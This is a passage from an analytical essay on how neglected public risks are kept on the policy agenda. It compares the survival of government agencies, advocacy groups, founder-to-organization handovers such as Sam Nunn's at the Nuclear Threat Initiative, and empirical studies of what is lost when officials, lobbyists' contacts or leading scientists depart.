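A standing organization can carry an issue from one policy window to the next only if it lasts that long. Political scientists used to assume that government agencies almost never close. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, tested this by checking how many of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. He found that 148 did and 27, about 15 per cent, had gone.

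Lewis got a very different result. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, to trace 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives this as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

Differences between the samples explain most of the gap. Kaufman started with organizations that existed in 1923, so he missed any that had died young before then. He also missed any agency that opened and closed between 1923 and 1973, the two years he compared. Lewis followed agencies from their first year, so he counted the early deaths. Kaufman also studied only agencies in the executive departments, which may be safer than independent bodies. Lewis describes Kaufman's sample as 421 agencies, which would make the death rate only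 6 per cent, but that total includes 246 newer agencies that could not have been among the dead, because Kaufman counted them only if they were alive in 1973.

The two men also counted slightly different things. Lewis treated an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. His figure does not apply neatly to bodies that look after risks, because he left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the manual, and governments often give neglected risks to such bodies.

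Still, his data allow a rough estimate of how likely an agency is to survive a long quiet period. They contain 251 endings in about 6,500 agency-years, or just under 4 per cent a year. At a steady 4 per cent, 44 agencies in every 100 would still exist after twenty years. At half that risk, 67 would. An agency therefore has a reasonable chance of lasting through a twenty-year gap, but its survival is far from certain. Neither Kaufman nor Lewis offers a comparable figure for advocates.

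Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being closed peaks about five years after it starts. They reason that creating an agency is a gamble, because its officials may defy politicians' wishes or do the job badly, and that closing one is costly and irreversible, so politicians wait to see how it turns out. An office founded after a disaster would therefore be most at risk at about the time most voters have stopped thinking about the disaster.

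Changes in party control add to the danger. In Lewis's estimates, an agency's yearly risk of closing rose by about 67 per cent when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk more than tripled if one party controlled both Congress and the White House when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Because a change of government is one of the events that open policy windows, people who rely on an office to be ready for the next window are most likely to lose it at a time when one may open.

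Federal agencies may even be unusually fragile. Kaufman found that government organizations ended less often than businesses failed, but his sample consisted of hardier organizations. Glor (2013) reviewed published studies of organizational mortality, expecting private firms to have the highest rates, but found the highest average in the American federal government.

However, keeping an issue alive depends less on an agency's survival than on whether its work continues. Lewis notes that Congress rarely gives up a function once it has taken it on. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining functions. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress had founded after a series of deadly mine explosions, also closed, but its mine safety research moved to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health.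 When an individual advocate leaves work unfinished, no successor takes it over by default.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent analysis of science and technology, and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans had won control of both chambers. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, but the office has no staff to update its reports, which are still available in online archives, or to explain them to new members. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four* (2012) compares this closure with the survival of the National Endowment for the Arts, which Congress also tried to abolish, and argues that a vibrant network of supporters protects an agency under attack. The technology office mainly served congressional committees, so few people outside Congress had a reason to fight for it.

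### The objection that offices play safe

A standing organization may survive by neglecting its issue. Critics argue that the people who run such offices avoid controversy and protect their budgets, and they have good reason to. Lewis describes the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, whose cotton price forecasts displeased some members of Congress and whose community survey in Mississippi angered Southern conservatives because of its racial overtones. When the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953, the new agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, closed the bureau and divided its functions between two other services. Officials elsewhere could conclude that publishing unwelcome findings would put their own offices at risk.

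A timid organization can also try to protect itself by winning allies. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal body that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the South. Its leaders secured local support by giving established farming interests a part in running its agricultural programme, and those interests then shaped what the authority did. An office that works on a risk could likewise keep its funding by giving the industry that creates the risk a say in how the office describes it.

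Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* made the same complaint about budgets in 1976, using the Federal Energy Administration as its example. The agency began in late 1973 as a response to the Arab oil embargo and was meant to regulate oil and gas and promote conservation for a couple of years. The magazine compared it to a militia that had become a standing army by 1976, with independence from foreign oil as its reason to stay. The article predicted that the agency would be permanent, but Congress folded it into the new Department of Energy the next year.

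Anyone worried about the next embargo would have wanted much of what the magazine complained about. Officials who need a budget have to argue each year that the danger is real, including in years when nobody else will. Their motive may be selfish, and they may exaggerate the parts of the problem their agency knows how to handle, but their arguments keep the problem on a committee's calendar. Defenders of organizations can add that a field doesn't have to rely on one office. A professional society can publish a criticism that a government scientist would have trouble getting cleared, while the scientist can keep the measurements going.

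This reply is persuasive for earthquakes, where the federal programme has mostly asked Congress for research money and given builders technical advice. It is weaker for rules that impose costs on a few powerful firms. Officials who deal with those firms every week, and whose budget depends on legislators the firms support, have strong reasons to call an accident bad luck. The survival figures can't show whether officials have done this, or whether an office still does its work.

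## The case for groups and for handing an issue from a person to an organization

Many cases involve both individuals and organizations, so some scholars focus on groups, or on the handover from a founder to an organization, rather than choosing between a person and an office. Proxmire spoke for the Genocide Convention every day, but his staff wrote many of the speeches. The earthquake programme had the support of scientific societies and of Frank Press in the White House.

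### The National Woman's Party after 1945

In a well-known 1989 study, the sociologist Verta Taylor described how the National Woman's Party kept an issue alive through a long bad period. Alice Paul had led the party in the campaign for American women's right to vote. After women won the vote in 1920, the party turned to an Equal Rights Amendment to the Constitution. By the late 1940s it had few allies. A popular 1947 book described feminists as severe neurotics, and no other organization still called itself feminist.

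Taylor called the party an "abeyance structure," meaning an organization that holds a movement's committed members together, along with their aims and contacts, when the movement has no hope of a mass following. She listed five features of such organizations:

- They keep the same people for a long time. Some of the party's members had joined during the suffrage campaign and were still active decades later.
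- Their members are committed enough to stay when staying has a cost, which for the party's members included ridicule and isolation.
- They are exclusive. A growing movement can take in almost anyone, but a shrinking one may last longer with a few people who agree. One member described the party as an "elect body" with a single aim.
- They are centralized, so a few experienced leaders can keep the work steady.
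- They have a culture of their own, with friendships and a shared history that make membership worthwhile when there are no victories.

The party had 60,000 members in the last years of the suffrage campaign, about 4,000 by 1945 and 1,400 by 1952, when it counted only 200 as active. Yet Taylor credits its members with a crucial part in establishing President Kennedy's commission on the status of women in 1961 and in getting sex included in the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination in 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the original statement of purpose of the National Organization for Women, founded in 1966, belonged to the party.

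Of a keeper's four jobs, the party did best at maintaining the problem definition and the proposal, a short amendment that needed little revision. It did worst at claiming attention, but this mattered less than it might have because the civil rights movement opened the policy window in 1964 and the party's members only had to use it.

The League of Women Voters also sustained the movement. After women won the vote, the largest suffrage organization disbanded, and many of its members moved into what became the League. According to *Women and Politics, 1920–70* (Cobble 2009), the League kept alive an older tradition of women acting in politics above and apart from the parties. If the National Woman's Party had closed in 1945, women would still have had a national political organization, but they would have lost the main advocate of the Equal Rights Amendment, which the League opposed at the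 time. Taylor studied a movement that revived, and small, exclusive groups whose cause never came back have been studied less, so her five features describe how one group survived and may not predict which others will.

### Shared beliefs and shared careers

A group can also spread across many organizations. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, two American political scientists, argued in their "advocacy coalition framework" that the people who contest a policy sort themselves into a few coalitions. A coalition may include legislators, agency staff, lobbyists, researchers and journalists. Its members share core beliefs about how serious a problem is, what causes it and who should deal with it, and they coordinate to some degree. Because such beliefs change slowly, Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith held that researchers should follow a policy for a decade or more. A coalition can stay together over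 that time even as individual members come and go.

Shared belief can help keep a neglected risk on the agenda because some members of a coalition remain when others leave. If a committee chair who is convinced that her state's old brick schools will collapse in an earthquake loses her seat, a state geologist and a parents' association who share her conviction are still there. But their conviction doesn't oblige either of them to act. Each can agree that somebody should redraft the school safety bill and leave it to the other, which is Olson's problem on a smaller scale. Shared belief also may not be what holds coalitions together. Bandelow and Hornung (2020), in *Policy programme cycles through old and new programmatic groups*, cite studies in which trust and resources sometimes mattered more to cooperation.

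Bandelow and Hornung think careers explain more than beliefs do. They use the term "programmatic group" for people inside the state who have worked together, identify with one another and commit to a common programme of reform, partly because its success will bring them better posts and more authority. Such a group has a selfish reason to keep its proposal alive, which is useful when the public has lost interest.

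Their example is German health policy. From 1987 to 1990 a parliamentary commission of inquiry examined the structure of statutory health insurance, the system of sickness funds that covers most Germans. Its members came from different parties and parts of the health system and did not share an ideology. Their work produced a programme called "Competition in a Solidaristic Framework," which made the sickness funds compete within a system that still shared costs between the healthy and the sick. In interviews, members confirmed that they had helped one another into higher posts.

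The group got its first law in 1992, after the parties negotiated a compromise in Lahnstein. Further laws followed in 2003 and 2007, and the last major reform, on the pricing of new medicines, took effect in 2011. Germany changed its governing coalition three times in those years, in 1998, 2005 and 2009. Lewis found that changes of party control put American agencies at much greater risk, but the German programme continued, probably because many of its supporters held posts in the ministry and the insurance system that do not change hands after elections. These supporters also kept the programme from becoming tied to any one politician.

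A group this secure can also keep other ideas out. Bandelow and Hornung describe a rival proposal for a single "citizen insurance," which failed even though most members of the dominant group supported it on its merits. Its backers were partisan politicians who polarized opinion, and its main advocate was in personal conflict with the group's leaders. "The reformers of today become the conservatives of tomorrow," Bandelow and Hornung write. An advocate for a new risk might therefore find that the people best placed to help are defending the programme they built their careers on.

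After 2011 the group declined. Leading members reached retirement age, others quarrelled over particular decisions, and some were disappointed by what the reforms had achieved. A group that forms on a single commission is likely to lose members to retirement at around the same time, because many of them will be at a similar stage of their careers. Someone who was 40 when the commission began was 64 in 2011.

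The group's fortunes match the programme's partly by definition, because Bandelow and Hornung treat a programme as over when none of its supporters hold key posts. Laws can outlast the group, and the central fund that has collected health contributions since the 2007 reform kept operating as the reformers retired. Their evidence consists of some 20 interviews, and they chose the case because other theories explained it poorly. Health insurance is also never neglected the way earthquakes are, since a German government has to deal with its costs every year. The case is good evidence that a group can keep a programme moving through several changes of government, but it can't show how a group would manage twenty years in which no minister cared.

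### From a founder to an organization

Scholars who favour a handover would accept that the group's members were going to retire, and ask what they had built by then. Bernier and Hafsi (2007), in *The Changing Nature of Public Entrepreneurship*, offer a theory of when individuals matter and when they give way. They define an entrepreneur as someone who builds a public organization or makes it much better at providing services, as distinct from Kingdon's policy entrepreneur. Their theory is therefore more about what happens inside an organization than how an issue reaches the agenda.

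In their account, a forceful individual dominates when an organization or its task is new, the government is strong enough to take a risk, money is available, and there are few rules. One of their examples is William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, who could negotiate directly with each of the two main groups he faced, companies and environmentalists.

Success then brings more activities, which compete for money, and ministers respond with controls. The entrepreneurs often leave for private business, and the organization settles into routine administration. Bernier and Hafsi expect little or no entrepreneurship in this period. Eventually the organization becomes so rigid that public dissatisfaction or a crisis forces it to change. By then it is too complex for one person to remake, so many people at different levels each improve a part of it. Bernier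 and Hafsi call this "systemic entrepreneurship" and argue that it gives the founder's changes a lasting effect.

Bernier and Hafsi draw their evidence for systemic entrepreneurship from Canadian public bodies that won prizes for innovation. Alberta's public service lost nearly 9,000 jobs between 1992 and 1997, along with much of its experience and institutional memory. It responded by training leaders at every level and setting common job standards so that staff could move between ministries. Employee satisfaction rose from 68 per cent in 1997 to 85 per cent in 2000. No single person was responsible for these changes, though Bernier and Hafsi stress that senior managers had to encourage the work.

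Alberta's losses also show that a standing organization can lose its institutional memory. Records and replaceable staff protect that memory when one person leaves, but not when several thousand do.

Bernier and Hafsi interviewed participants in eight award-winning projects and described three of them closely. They acknowledge that the eight are not a representative sample, and because all of them won awards, the sample includes only successes. The evidence for the three stages also comes mostly from different organizations, so the theory's main claim, that a single organization passes through all three in order, still needs testing.

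If they are right, work on a neglected risk is most likely to stall during the routine period. For example, a government creates an earthquake office after a disaster, and an energetic first director builds it and leaves. The staff then run the grants and file the reports, but nobody presses for anything new until a crisis, possibly the next earthquake, forces a change.

A founder might avoid this by changing how other officials work before leaving. *Why does the combination of policy entrepreneur and institutional entrepreneur roles matter* (Bakir, Akgunay and Coban, 2021) studies such an attempt in Turkey after the 2008 global financial crisis. Turkish officials wanted "macroprudential" rules, which protect the financial system as a whole instead of checking each bank separately. A typical rule limits the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the house. Such rules need several agencies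 to act together, but those agencies had different purposes. A central bank focuses on prices, a supervisor on the health of individual banks, and a treasury on growth and public debt.

Bakir and colleagues argue that a policy idea is most likely to take hold in this situation when one capable person fills two roles. The person promotes the measure as a policy entrepreneur and, as an institutional entrepreneur, changes the bodies and procedures through which officials decide. Doing both takes persuasion and the use of official power to build a coalition among the agencies.

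As Turkey's deputy prime minister for economic and financial affairs from 2009 to 2015, Ali Babacan was well placed to bring financial officials together. In 2011, a few weeks before an election, the government announced a Financial Stability Committee made up of the central bank, the Treasury, the banking supervisor, the securities regulator and the deposit insurance fund. The committee gave their officials a regular place to meet, so they no longer needed a minister to convene them.

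Babacan should share the credit with the governor of the central bank, who also worked to win the Treasury's political support for unconventional measures, and with the bank's staff, who had to learn a new way of thinking about financial risk. *Committee on Financial Stability*, a commentary from the Turkish think tank TEPAV, argued that the committee would hinder policy coordination, even though it seemed at first like a good way to improve it. TEPAV later published a call to revise the committee's governance so that it could serve its purpose.

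The only test of the handover is what happened after Babacan's term as deputy prime minister ended in 2015. A committee of agency heads is only as independent as the agencies. SOAS's *DR Mehmet Kerem Coban* summarizes research in which Coban and Fulya Apaydin argue that political decisions about economic growth affect how much autonomy Turkish regulators have, and that Turkey's growth has depended on unstable flows of foreign money. A government that wants more lending before an election can keep the committee but press its members to relax the rules. Local officials who run low-carbon experiments in China face a similar problem if they are transferred before their schemes are secure.

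### Sam Nunn and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator from Georgia, worked with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana, on a 1991 law under which the United States helped to secure and dismantle the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. When Nunn left the Senate in January 1997, the issue already had an organization and a second champion, because the Defense Department was running the programme and Lugar remained in the Senate, where he served until 2013.

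In 2001 Nunn and the broadcaster Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private nonprofit. According to the Atlanta newspaper AJC, Turner provided much of the early money, while Nunn drew on what he had learned in the Senate about the former Soviet arsenals. Nunn had moved from a Senate seat, which depended on reelection, to an organization that could appoint his successor.

Nunn ran NTI for 16 years. Its first change of leader came on 1 June 2017, when former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz became chief executive. Nunn stayed as co-chairman of the board and continued to work on projects, as NTI's *Ernest J. Moniz Named New CEO of Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017) had announced he would.

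The next handover was larger. NTI announced that Moniz and Joan Rohlfing, its president and chief operating officer, would step down in 2025, with Moniz staying until his successor arrived. Rohlfing left in June. Christine Wormuth, a former secretary of the army, took over from Moniz on 17 November 2025, and NTI (2025) counts her as its third chief executive. The board has since elected Ray Rothrock, a technology executive, to succeed Nunn as chair. Rothrock had joined the board while Moniz was in charge, so the organization had time to get to know him before choosing him as chair.

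Maintaining proposals was the easiest of Nunn's four jobs as a keeper to hand over to NTI. NTI has permanent programmes with paid staff, and in September 2026 it was recruiting a senior officer for its nuclear policy programme, according to its *Senior Program Officer/Director, Global Nuclear Policy Program (GNPP)*. The person hired can revise a proposal without having known Nunn in the Senate.

NTI also inherited a definition of the problem, but has since widened it. Nunn and Lugar's law dealt with the weapons of one collapsing state. NTI now describes its concern as nuclear, biological and emerging technology threats, and Moniz listed new work on nuclear energy and a growing biosecurity programme among the achievements of his eight years. NTI's *Nuclear Scaling Initiative Unites Nuclear Energy Leaders and Experts* (2026) reports that a joint project of NTI and two other organizations began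 a campaign in February 2026 to expand American nuclear power. One of those two organizations, the EFI Foundation, grew out of an energy research group that Moniz founded.

The campaign still reflects the old concern, since it opposes reprocessing used reactor fuel partly because that puts plutonium usable in weapons into the fuel cycle. Even so, NTI, which works to reduce nuclear danger, now also helps promote reactors, and this change fits the interests of its second leader at least as well as those of its first. A new leader can redefine the problem an organization works on, which is an advantage if biological or AI risks have become more urgent. But anyone who relied on NTI to keep attention on one particular danger would have to check how much of its effort still goes to that danger.

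NTI has mostly replaced Nunn's contacts instead of inheriting them. Moniz knew the energy department, and Wormuth, a former army secretary, knew the Pentagon. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, led the search that chose Wormuth. Under her, Todd Young, a sitting Republican senator from Indiana, joined the board as an honorary member. NTI quotes Nunn comparing Young to Lugar, Nunn's old partner from the same state. Because trust does not transfer, it is sensible to appoint people who already have contacts, but this is open mainly to organizations prestigious enough to attract them, which a mining-safety institute with three staff would not be.

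Nunn's personal ability to get attention was the hardest of the four to pass on. He had helped write the law and had spent years on the subject, so journalists and officials had a reason to listen to him that did not come from NTI. Moniz and Wormuth could command attention because of their own, different careers in government. NTI has not yet tested whether officials would listen to a chief executive who had never held high office.

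Some continuity came from people below the chief executive. Carmen MacDougall, who became chief operating officer under Wormuth, had held leadership positions at NTI for 16 years, so she had worked under all three chief executives. Moniz and Rohlfing left in the same year, so someone like her may have carried over more working knowledge than any formal handover did.

NTI is a favourable case, with a rich co-founder and former senior officials willing to run it. Most of the evidence also comes from its own announcements, and organizations rarely announce that a succession has gone badly. NTI has kept working on nuclear policy for nine years since Nunn stepped down as chief executive. But he stayed on its board for most of that time, so it is much less clear how NTI would do without him.

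### When founders stay and groups grow old

A founder who stays, as Nunn did, can introduce the successor to people and explain old decisions. But the founder can also make it hard for the successor to change anything, because donors may keep calling the founder and staff who dislike a new policy can appeal to the founder. Founders also tend to misjudge whether anyone else could do the work, even though they are usually the best judges of the work itself.

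Alice Paul's leadership of the National Woman's Party shows how a dominant leader can damage an organization. Serious conflict over her autocratic style broke out at least twice. State branches wanted to recruit more members, but the national leadership refused. In 1947 a letter to Paul accused her of treating herself and a small circle as a superior elite and the other members as "the commonfolk." The party lost members in that dispute and again in 1953, in years when it was attracting hardly any new ones. Taylor thought exclusiveness and central control helped the party survive, but they also left it with few people who could take over.

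Taylor's study gives less support than it first appears to for the view that groups avoid key-person dependence, because one woman dominated the party. The German reformers are a better example, since they had no single leader whose departure would have ended the programme, but they lacked a younger generation. Bandelow and Hornung explain that programmatic groups need somewhere to form, and that the German commission was a one-off. In France, the national school of administration trained most of the people who later held powerful posts, so new groups could keep forming there.

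A steady supply of new groups depends on a standing organization that brings younger people together, even if that organization never takes up the issue itself. For a neglected risk, this might be a university department, a professional society or a fellowship programme. Earthquake engineering has had such organizations for most of a century, but a newer risk may have only the people who first noticed it, all of about the same age.

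## How much is lost when a key person leaves

The four views on who keeps an issue alive imply different losses when a key person leaves. If persistence and trust belong to people, most of the work should stop when the person goes. If an organization or a coalition holds the work together, the loss should be small and brief. If the issue depends on succession, the loss should vary with how well somebody prepared the handover. Researchers can test this by following the same policy or field before and after a departure. The best studies of this kind concern Chinese officials, Washington lobbyists and leading scientists. None followed advocates for neglected risks, so the results apply only partly to them.

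### Separating the person from the place

A city that produces many new policies may have an inventive leader, or it may be rich and well-staffed enough to produce them under any leader. Researchers have trouble telling which it is if the leader never works anywhere else. They can more easily tell in China, where the Communist Party regularly moves senior local officials from one place to another.

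Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, used this rotation on a very large scale. They identified 115,679 policies that Chinese governments carried out between 2004 and 2020, using 3.7 million government documents, and traced each policy to the government that first mentioned it. About 82 per cent started with local governments. They then gave every prefecture, the tier of government below the province, a yearly innovation score. A prefecture scores well if it was early to adopt policies that many others adopted later. If sixty prefectures eventually adopt a policy, the first earns 60 points for it, the third earns 20 and the last earns one. The yearly score is the average across all the locally invented policies the prefecture carried out.

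Suppose an official moves from running one prefecture to running another. If her new prefecture's score rises when she arrives, and her old one's drops under her successor, she is probably the cause. If neither score changes, the difference between them comes from the prefectures themselves. With enough such moves, researchers can estimate a separate effect for each official, prefecture and calendar year.

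Officials accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in innovation scores, about five times as much as prefectures, which accounted for about 6 per cent. The estimate for prefectures is imprecise, so the true ratio could be well above or below five. The calendar year accounted for another 13 per cent, and about half of the variation remained unexplained.

Luo and colleagues argue that five is a minimum, because their method overstates the importance of places when officials move only occasionally. But five may also be too high. Leading officials usually stay in a post for three to five years, so the estimate for each one is based on only a few yearly scores and may partly reflect luck. The party also doesn't assign officials at random, and if it sends known innovators to cities that are ready for change, the officials get credit for the cities' readiness.

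The same calculation came out differently for policies that began with the central government. Officials accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in how promptly prefectures took up these policies, prefectures for 9 per cent and the calendar year for 31 per cent. This supports part of the case for standing organizations, since it suggests that an issue depends less on a particular person when it has a mandate from above.

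Lu (2023), in *Leadership Rotations and the Convergence of Subnational Economic Policies in China*, found that provincial leaders also take their policies with them. Lu compared the annual work reports of China's provinces from 2005 to 2019, when 47 leaders moved directly from one of the top two posts in one province to one of the top two in another. Reports overseen by the same leader in different provinces were more alike than other reports, and those provinces also divided their spending more similarly. In one of Lu's examples, Wang Jun worked on coal mine safety, a neglected risk, as the second most senior leader of Shanxi and continued those policies when he became the most senior leader of Inner Mongolia. An advocate who moves can therefore bring an issue to a new place, but this does little to help the place they left.

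### What happens to a policy after its creator leaves

Luo and colleagues also tracked individual policies for five years before and after the departure of the party secretary (a prefecture's most senior official) who had introduced them. Adoption showed no sign of slowing before the departure. Afterwards, the number of places adopting the policy each year fell by 41.6 per cent and did not recover.

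The fall was largest when the departing official was not promoted. Luo and colleagues explain it by political credit. Officials encourage other places to adopt the policies they invent because a widely copied policy helps their careers, and they lose interest when they can no longer claim all the credit. In a summary of their work, Luo and colleagues report that before 2013 a clear lead in innovation raised an official's chances of promotion by about 8 per cent. A successor has even less reason to encourage adoption, since much of the credit would go to someone else. Some places may also have copied a policy to please an official who seemed likely to be promoted, and stopped when he retired or was passed over.

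Each of these prefectures still had a government with a budget and staff after its party secretary left, so the finding is evidence against the idea that an organization's survival is enough to keep it promoting an issue. But a prefecture carries out almost 1,500 policies in an average year and has no particular duty to spread any of them. An earthquake commission with one subject and an annual report to write has more reason to keep promoting its issue.

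Luo and colleagues found a smaller fall, of 22.9 per cent, when the central government minister behind a policy left. A ministry may be better than a prefecture at keeping its policies going because it has national authority and permanent specialists. But central policies already reach about four times as many places as local ones in their first three years, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of the organizations.

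A policy can also reach the national government after its creator leaves. About a quarter of local inventions eventually reached it, on average almost six years after they began. By then, most of the officials who started them would have moved on. As party secretary of Zhejiang province, Xi Jinping introduced a system for evaluating public spending in 2006, and the central government adopted it in 2011, when he was China's vice-president. His case fits the finding that policies do better when their creators are promoted, but few advocates can expect a promotion like his.

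It is hard to say how much of the 41.6 per cent fall would apply to a risk advocate in a democracy. Luo and colleagues contrast China, where officials drive local policymaking, with the United States, where the places matter more. A party secretary can also give orders, so his departure removes more than his persistence. On the other hand, his policy is already in force somewhere when he leaves, whereas an advocate's proposal may exist only as a draft. The reason for the fall transfers best, since a new senator or agency head anywhere may prefer a cause of her own to one that people associate with her predecessor. It applies less to an advocate such as a retired engineer who never wanted the credit.

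A policy can survive where it began even after it stops spreading. In *Temporary Leaders and Stable Institutions*, Gong (2022) studied this kind of survival in four Chinese cities that joined a national programme of low-carbon experiments at about the same time and all later lost senior officials. Gong drew on 127 interviews from 2012 to 2018 with officials, researchers, companies and others involved in the work.

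Gong found that the experiments could continue after their mayors left office if mid-level officials had built them into the city's rules and routines. These officials often spend their whole careers in one city. They had their own reasons to continue the experiments, including a bigger budget for their agency, the approval of the supervisor who could recommend them for promotion, and in some cases an interest in the subject.

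The mayor who had championed Zhenjiang's low-carbon experiment left, but Zhou Derong, an official who had worked closely with him, became vice-director of the city's planning bureau and kept the experiment on the bureau's agenda. His staff drafted standards for judging low-carbon cities, and the province adopted them. The city also set up a permanent low-carbon division with four full-time officials. Xiamen, by contrast, moved responsibility for its programme in 2010 to a bureau where nobody senior took it up, and a new party secretary, who arrived in 2013, promoted his own "Beautiful Xiamen" strategy instead.

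Nanchang's experiment survived three changes of leadership between 2010 and 2018, although the city's leaders had doubts about it from the start. Liu Hua, the chief economist at the planning bureau, kept it going. His bureau drafted the city's annual work report, so he could write low-carbon projects into it and make them official priorities. In 2016 he secured a law that gave low-carbon projects a fund of 5 million yuan a year. In March 2017 the authorities removed him from office and investigated him for taking bribes. When Gong visited in 2018, nobody had spent any of the fund, because the bureau had never published the rules for applying.

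Nanchang was therefore as dependent on one person as any city in the study by Luo and colleagues, but that person was two or three levels below the mayor. Similarly, a risk agency's director may be easier to replace than the deputy who knows how the budget works. NTI's chief operating officer, who had served under all three of its chief executives, may have been another such key person.

Shenzhen is the only case in which an experiment survived the loss of the person who led it. Tang Jie, a vice-mayor, helped the city pass China's first law on carbon trading in 2013 and open a carbon exchange. He retired in 2016 and the mayor changed a year later, but the exchange continued, with 40 to 50 full-time staff, and in 2020 the city also passed a law on green finance. Tang left behind a law, an organization and the support of the city's leaders. Those who favour a handover would recommend this,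 though Shenzhen could afford it more easily than Nanchang because its economy was about five times the size.

Liu's departure is also a poor test of what happens when a key person simply leaves. According to investigators, he had used a low-carbon association to launder money, which gave his colleagues a reason to avoid the subject that his retirement would not have given them. He also admitted to Gong that he had promoted the law to impress the national government, although it would be hard to carry out, so the fund might have stalled even if he had stayed. Gong relied heavily on mid-level officials to explain what had happened, so the interviews may exaggerate how much such officials matter.

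Lu's evidence from the provinces is less encouraging than Gong's from the cities. The similarity between provinces that had shared a leader may have disappeared soon after the leader left, which suggests that most leaders did not pass on their priorities. But Lu measured what governments announced in their reports, while Gong looked at whether anyone was still doing the work. Either can outlast the other. Nanchang's reports still mentioned low-carbon policy in 2018 and 2019, after progress had stopped.

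### Losing the person at the other end

An advocate can stay in post for decades and still lose access when the officials who trusted her leave. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2011) measured what one such contact is worth. It studied lobbyists who had once worked on the staff of a member of Congress, and tracked their revenue when that member left. The departure didn't change what the lobbyists knew about legislation, so a sudden drop in revenue would have to come from the lost connection.

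American law requires lobbying firms to report what each client pays them and which lobbyists served the client. One study used these reports for 1998 to 2008 to compare 88 lobbyists who had worked for senators who then left office with lobbyists whose former employers, in the same chamber and party, stayed. When a senator left, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical former staff member. Revenue showed no decline before the senator left, fell within the first six months afterwards, and was still 20 per cent down three years later.

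About half of the members of Congress who left retired voluntarily, so clients might have expected many of these exits. An early version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), reports that the drop also appeared in a small group of unexpected exits.

The loss depended on how powerful the departing politician was. Revenue fell by 36 per cent when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee and by 31 per cent when it was the Appropriations Committee, which controls spending. The researchers found no clear effect when the politician had not sat on either committee or its House equivalent. The departure of an ally who writes the budget would therefore hurt a dam safety advocate more than that of a sympathetic senator with no say over it.

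Blanes i Vidal and colleagues measured revenue rather than influence, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of what clients got for their money. They also followed only one relationship per lobbyist, although former staff members know many people in Congress. Lobbyists kept most of their revenue after losing that contact, presumably because they had other contacts and clients still wanted their expertise. A campaigner for a neglected risk may have only two or three friends in a legislature, so losing one could remove a larger share of her access.

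Those who favour individuals can cite this study as good evidence that contacts are personal. But it also weakens their case, because a persistent advocate can't control how long the people who trust her stay in office. If lost access takes more than three years to rebuild, a policy window could easily open and close in the meantime. An organization whose staff know several members of the same committee is better protected, unless those members all lose their seats at once.

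### Who takes over when a leading figure dies

Most departures are hard to interpret because people often leave when things are going badly. Deaths are less likely to have this problem. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age was 61, and about four in ten died suddenly. The researchers used the subject keywords, titles and abstracts of published articles to identify the small fields each scientist had worked in, then compared these with similar fields whose leading scientist had not died.

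After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published more, by 8.6 per cent on average according to a working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues. Many of these newcomers came from other fields and drew on different research, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. The newcomers took over, rather than the scientist's established competitors within the field.

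Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge such a prominent scientist. The star scientists had not generally kept them out by controlling grants or journals. Even after a star's death, fewer outsiders came in where the remaining collaborators were a close circle or could limit access to funding and publication. In the working paper, they concluded that star scientists tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

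A field may seem to depend on one person partly because that person's presence discourages others from joining. If the same is true of advocates, counting the others who work on an issue today will understate how many would take it up if the leading advocate left. Alice Paul's control of the National Woman's Party may have discouraged others in a similar way.

The deaths also show that an issue can survive while a particular approach to it declines. In the life sciences, the field gained new articles after a scientist's death, but collaborators who had shared that scientist's approach wrote fewer. Suppose the leading advocate for safer dams has argued that mine owners should not choose their own inspectors. After she dies, newcomers may bring more attention to dams but prefer early-warning sirens. Someone who cares about dam failures in general might welcome this, but anyone who thought she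 was right about the cause would be disappointed.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other sciences, and applying them to risk advocacy calls for more caution. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so plenty of trained people with salaries and laboratories could move into a vacant field. A neglected risk has few people waiting to work on it and little money to pay them. If its main advocate dies, collaborators may drift away as they did in the life sciences, but with no newcomers to replace them. The finding is probably more useful for an issue already popular enough to attract ambitious people than for one that a single person has kept going through twenty quiet years.

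### The chance that someone is still there

Suppose an advocate has a 10 per cent chance of leaving in any year, whether through retirement, defeat, illness or a better job offer, and that the next policy window is ten years away. The 10 per cent figure is invented, but at that rate the chance that she is still there after ten years is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. This is why many people prefer to rely on a group.

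If five advocates work on the issue and each independently has the same 10 per cent chance of leaving each year, each has a 65 per cent chance of being gone after ten years. The chance that all five have gone is 0.65⁵, or about 12 per cent, so the chance that at least one remains is about 88 per cent. It is very unlikely that all five will still be there, but the issue may need only one.

The assumption that the advocates leave independently is weak, because they may all work for one institute, depend on one donor or owe their access to one party. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a single shock during the decade, such as the donor losing interest, removes all five, the chance that someone remains falls from 88 to 71 per cent.

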